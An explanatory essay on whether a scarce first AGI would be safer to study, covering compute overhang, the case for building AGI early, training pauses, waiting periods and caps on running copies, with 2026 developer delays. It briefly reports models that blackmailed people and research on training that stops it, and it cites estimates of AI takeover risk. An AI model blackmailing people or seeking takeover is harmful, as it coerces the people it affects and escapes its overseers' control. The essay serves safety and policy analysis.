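Soares thinks some problems take years however many people work on them, because they require new concepts. He doubts, for example, that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought. Scientific fields also tend to build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation grows up that knows the subject well enough to replace those ideas. If alignment needed three rounds of that, a rush of money and talent after the first AGI would not solve it in five years.

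The opposing view is that studying a real AGI would change what researchers need to discover. They may not need a complete theory of minds if they can observe an artificial one, and the best scientists would be much more interested in the problem once an AGI existed. Soares accepts that there might be many more researchers by then. In his model, they would speed up the work that can be divided among them, including observing how the AGI behaves, but not the work that takes decades.

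When an AGI is scarce, even the work of observing it is harder to divide among researchers. If 180 researchers took turns on the only copy, each would have it for eight minutes a day. They could spend the rest of their time analyzing records and examining the weights, but they would learn faster if each had a copy.

Perhaps the AGI could do the slow thinking itself. At ten times human speed, it would need two and a half years for one 25-year problem, or ten years for all four in turn. At a hundred times human speed, all four would take one year. But people find the answers to these conceptual problems the hardest to check, and they would be relying on the AGI before they knew whether to trust it.

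Gan's model and Soares's example therefore give very different estimates of what a short delay is worth. Gan assumes that every month of research makes the AGI somewhat safer, whereas in Soares's example the decisive results come only at the end. The experiments from 2026 fit Gan's assumption quite well for failures that researchers can measure. They provide little evidence about whether 25-year problems also exist, because nobody could detect one in a two-day test.

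### Who would get to run the experiments?

If only one or two machines can run the AGI, their owners decide who studies it. Chen and colleagues did not need permission to retrain their small models, because the weights are public. Independent researchers can also test many of the best commercial models by paying for access. To study a scarce AGI, they would probably have to ask the machine's owners for time on it and for permission to publish their findings.

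People who build a system tend to have the same blind spots as the people who made it safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that a separate team, perhaps from outside the company, try to break a developer's safeguards. But for security, it also recommends giving fewer people access to the weights. An owner who followed that second recommendation strictly could prevent theft but leave outsiders unable to check whether the AGI was safe.

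Scarcity also concentrates power if the AGI can solve problems that nobody else can. Its owners alone would choose which problems it works on and who benefits, and a long delay would let them do so for years. A monopoly on an AGI only as useful as 40 skilled people would give them little power. Having many owners would spread the power but make it more likely that one of them was reckless.

The owners would also have a strong financial reason to limit experiments, including their own. The Colossus deal set a price of up to $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. At that price, a machine with 470,000 of them would cost up to $64 million a day, and the owners would earn nothing to offset that on days when safety researchers had the AGI to themselves.

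## Does the argument favour building AGI early, or slowing its spread on purpose?

If a rare AGI is safer to study than a common one, people could try to make the first AGI rare in two ways. They could build it soon, before there is enough hardware to run many copies, or they could deliberately slow its spread.

### Sotala's case for starting early

Sotala's 2022 post, *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, argues that people have to understand how AGI works before they can align it, and that they learn this largely through capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more capable. Limited computing power and knowledge will keep that research fairly slow if it happens now, but if people put it off until they have much better hardware and neuroscience, it may come in a sudden burst that leaves safety researchers no time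 to use what they learn.

Sotala gave up research on AI strategy because any assumption about what AGI would be like could turn out to be wrong and make a whole paper meaningless. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, seemed to help by giving safety researchers real systems to study. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave confident but nonsensical answers to questions it lacked the information to answer. Even developers who cared only about accuracy had a reason to fix this problem.

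Later experiments support this part of the case. Kutasov and colleagues found which training stops a model from blackmailing people, and they could hardly have done so before models that blackmailed people existed. But this doesn't show that building such models sooner gives researchers more time to study them before AGI.

One commenter asked which of two schedules people would prefer. In the first, researchers have ten years to work on safety, but can study the right kind of AI, the kind that will become AGI, for only the last two. In the second, they have six years and can study the right kind throughout. If a year with the right kind is worth *w* years without it, the first schedule is worth 8 + 2*w* and the second is worth 6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 2, so the shorter schedule is better only if having the right kind of AI more than doubles what researchers achieve in a year. It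 might not do so for slow conceptual problems like those in Soares's example.

Another commenter doubted that ordinary capabilities research teaches people much about how AI works. The commenter argued that an engineer who tries a new engine and finds it runs surprisingly well learns very little compared with one who measures the temperature, pressure and friction inside it. Sotala replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine before they have the engine.

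### Would an early AGI be rarer?

Another reply in the thread questioned whether more capabilities research now would make AGI's development more gradual. If it wouldn't, bringing AGI forward by ten years would be like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for ten years. They would have the same final period to work in, but would lose the ten years of work they could have done before it.

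This commenter thought "we already have a massive hardware overhang", so a modest number of existing chips could run a superhuman AGI once somebody found the right algorithms. The remaining bottlenecks, such as imperfect software tools for programming chips, might delay scaling up by a few months in 2022 and a few weeks a decade later. On those figures, building AGI ten years sooner would gain a few months of gradual development but lose ten years of preparation. Byrnes's estimate that a gaming PC could probably run an AGI supports the same conclusion.

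In 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, took a view closer to Sotala's. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to adapt. It also reports that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

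*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should be willing to accept a somewhat earlier takeoff in exchange for a longer one. It also warns that the supply of computing power could jump later, through a new technology or a sudden increase in investment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument for building AGI early in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They call it "practically a non sequitur", because nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem. They also point out that once training ends, the hardware it used can run large numbers of fast copies. This is a strong objection given the earlier estimate of a million copies.

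They add that Altman showed the argument to be a hollow excuse by later rushing to build far more computing hardware. OpenAI's expansion has increased the number of copies that a first AGI could start with. Although a defender of Altman could say that chips already in use are not an overhang, OpenAI could quickly switch them from serving customers to running an AGI. This counts against Altman's consistency more than against the argument, which could be right even if he didn't act on it.

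Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* also casts doubt on the company's promises, comparing them to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil pledges to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

In Altman's post, OpenAI also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models. If factories kept making chips at the same rate under such an agreement, more of them would go to running existing models, and the owners of a later AGI could take over those chips. The agreement might be a good idea, but it could produce the overhang that building AGI early was supposed to avoid.

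### What does a year's difference buy?

According to the formula for the scale-up delay, building AGI a year earlier makes the delay a year longer but doesn't change the date when the AGI reaches a million copies. Suppose an AGI can start with 10,000 copies, and better hardware and software together multiply that number by 7.8 each year. It reaches a million copies after about 2.2 years. If the same AGI arrives a year later, and hardware and software have kept improving, it starts with 78,000 copies and reaches a million on the same date, after another 1.2 years.

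Building AGI a year early therefore replaces a year of preparation with a year in which AGI exists but is scarce. This could be worthwhile if researchers learn much more from a real AGI than from weaker systems, and if the AGI is safe enough to study.

But if a million copies can run on the first day, building AGI a year earlier gives people a year less to prepare without making it any scarcer at the start. This seems true in late 2026 for an AGI that costs about as much to run as today's large models. The case for building early would have been stronger in 1999, when computers were much scarcer. It would also be stronger now if there were good evidence that a single copy will need an enormous amount of hardware.

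Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a change from a surplus of computing power to a shortage. It notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly because many offices and homes already had computers and modems. An AGI's owners could take over chips from weaker models even during a shortage, so the 2026 chip shortage may not support building AGI early.

Stephen McAleese's 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* weighed the overhang against the value of preparation. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point.

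Waiting also exposes people to other dangers for longer. McAleese used Ord's estimates to put the danger from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats at about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the benefit of another year's research. Dangers from new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are a stronger reason to hurry, because they add up to about 8% over the century and an aligned superintelligence might help people survive them. Spread evenly, that 8% is still less than 0.1% a year.

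McAleese counted a hardware overhang as a disadvantage of waiting, partly because it could let a small laboratory build the first superintelligence, and large laboratories are easier to inspect and can better afford safety teams. Well-funded developers could buy hardware early to make sure that one of them got there first. But this might also make superintelligence arrive sooner, and McAleese thought the overall effect could easily be harmful. If each year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk, arriving ten years earlier would add ten points, so avoiding the overhang would have to remove more than that. McAleese did not estimate how much it would remove, and the one-point figure rests on a guess that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

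McAleese instead favoured slowing hardware progress. The first developers able to afford a superintelligence would still be few and visible, and people would have longer to prepare. Chipmakers have strong reasons to resist this, so McAleese thought it would be more feasible for cloud companies to refuse large amounts of hardware to customers they don't trust.

### When does a pause in training enlarge the overhang?

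A ban on large training runs has the opposite effect to building early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that such a ban directly increases the compute overhang. This is true if factories keep making chips during the ban and the eventual AGI can run on them.

If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a one-year pause lets the AGI start with 2.6 times as many copies. If engineers also keep cutting the computing power needed to run a model by two-thirds each year, it starts with 7.8 times as many. A six-week pause increases the number by about 12% with hardware growth alone, or 27% with both.

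People who expect the first AGI to be very scarce have the most reason to worry about a pause. If the AGI would have started with a million copies, a one-year pause that raises this to 2.6 million leaves the scale-up delay at zero and gives people an extra year to prepare. If it would have started with 100 copies, reaching a million would have taken about 4.5 years at the faster rate, and a five-year pause would eliminate that delay.

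A long ban on training larger models could also reduce chip production, because companies would want fewer chips for training. But they also buy chips to serve customers, and some pause proposals would allow that service to continue.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a temporary pause in which AI companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They could still earn money, and presumably buy chips, but could not train anything new. The post acknowledges that companies might generate training data in advance, and that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Both would make the restart faster, because companies would have data ready for the next model and would need fewer chips to run each copy of it.

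When training is delayed, better methods can accumulate as well as chips. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that this creates an "algorithmic overhang", because researchers keep finding improvements during the delay and the next training run can use them all at once. annawang therefore proposes that a company be allowed to keep training a model, but that its staff use it only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

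The size of the backlog of new methods depends on whether researchers need computing power to find them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on the computing power available for experiments. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. On that assumption, a limit on all computing leaves a smaller backlog than a ban on large training runs alone. The model rules out a runaway in which AI research speeds itself up on a fixed stock of chips.

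### What did developers delay in 2026?

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. The company's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

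On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had roughly two months to repair their software before the public could use anything similar. A restricted release like this controls who can use a model and for what, but it doesn't by itself limit how many copies the developer runs.

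Later in the year, Anthropic began to slow the development of new models. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. As in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the basic reasoning is that people need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AIs won't destroy humanity.

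In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

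As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was pausing at all, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and already been planning to use the chips for later stages of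 their training.

The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply again to each new model. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

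Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are not longer because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently support Lifland's.

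Gan estimates that a year of safety research cuts later hazards to 36% of what they would otherwise be, which gives a rough idea of how much the pretraining delay helps. At that rate, six weeks of research lowers the hazard from the next model by about 11%. But if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only two or three days, the extra research lowers their hazard by less than 1%. The delay could still do a lot of good if Anthropic uses it to prevent the theft of its weights, a benefit Gan's figure doesn't measure.

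Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach an AI it could no longer stop, and made no progress during any of the waits, they would delay that AI by only 84 days. Häggström thinks the company should stop whether or not its rivals do.

Amodei argues that halting AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended this position by arguing that if Anthropic has an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have only 60%, Anthropic makes the world less safe by leaving the race. This defense depends on those numbers, and every developer is likely to believe that it is more careful than its rivals.

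Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since American companies are at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones, such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resuming it slowly if China refuses.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of Anthropic's earlier temporary slowdowns. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026). He also wanted companies to use the time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

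### Limits on chips, copies and release

Anthropic's measures mostly postpone the next model, while the 2022 argument is about the number of copies of a finished one. Different limits affect the two in different ways:

| Limit | What it slows | What can build up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | The arrival of AGI | Chips, training data and better methods |
| Limit on chip production | The arrival of AGI and the growth in copies | Better methods |
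| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | The arrival of successors | Copies doing other work |
| Cap on running copies | The growth in copies | Chips that could run more copies |
| Restricted release | Use by the public | Copies inside the company |

Of these, only a limit on chip production can both postpone AGI and make it scarcer than it would otherwise have been on the same date. Suppose the limit cuts annual growth in capacity from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. With no improvement in software, an AGI that starts with 10,000 copies would then take almost ten years to reach a million, instead of about five. If software also improved threefold a year, the wait would rise only from 2.2 years to 2.9. If existing chips could run a million copies, the limit would come too late to make the AGI scarce.

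The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period, under which developers might be allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then be using a model before its developer's researchers could use it to build the next one. This would give society experience with the model but would not keep it rare. However, if the rule covered research on running costs, the owners of a scarce AGI could not use it to find ways of running more copies during those nine months.

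Capping the number of running copies is the most direct way to create the delay that the 2022 commenter had in mind. An owner with enough chips for a million copies could start with one and raise the cap tenfold every four months. Reaching a million would take two years, and the owner could stop at any step if problems appeared.

Outsiders would find such a cap hard to check. Inspectors could count data centers if one copy filled the largest in the world, but if each copy needed only a few chips, they would have to know what software the chips were running. For its own proposals, the AI Futures Project wants auditors to have extensive access to AI companies so they can check how much computing power goes to customers, safety research and developing new models. Counting copies would probably require similar access.

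The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating the danger from each company's operations. In its example, a takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to AI takeover, and regulation might reduce that to about 40%. With three leading companies, that would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each. Such a rule could allow more copies only with good evidence that they were safe, but the companies would have a strong interest in persuading the assessors that the risk was low.

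A cap on copies is also easy to undo. Abecassis notes that a leading lab could have many very fast AIs if it switched its computing power from development to running models. An owner could abandon a cap on copies within days, whereas it would take years to build the chips that a production limit had prevented.

Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, and the best open-weight models are not far behind. If one company capped the number of copies of its AGI and the others didn't, somebody else might run a similar system without a cap within a few months. For the delay to last years, rivals would have to accept the same limit, and their governments would need a way to check that they were complying.
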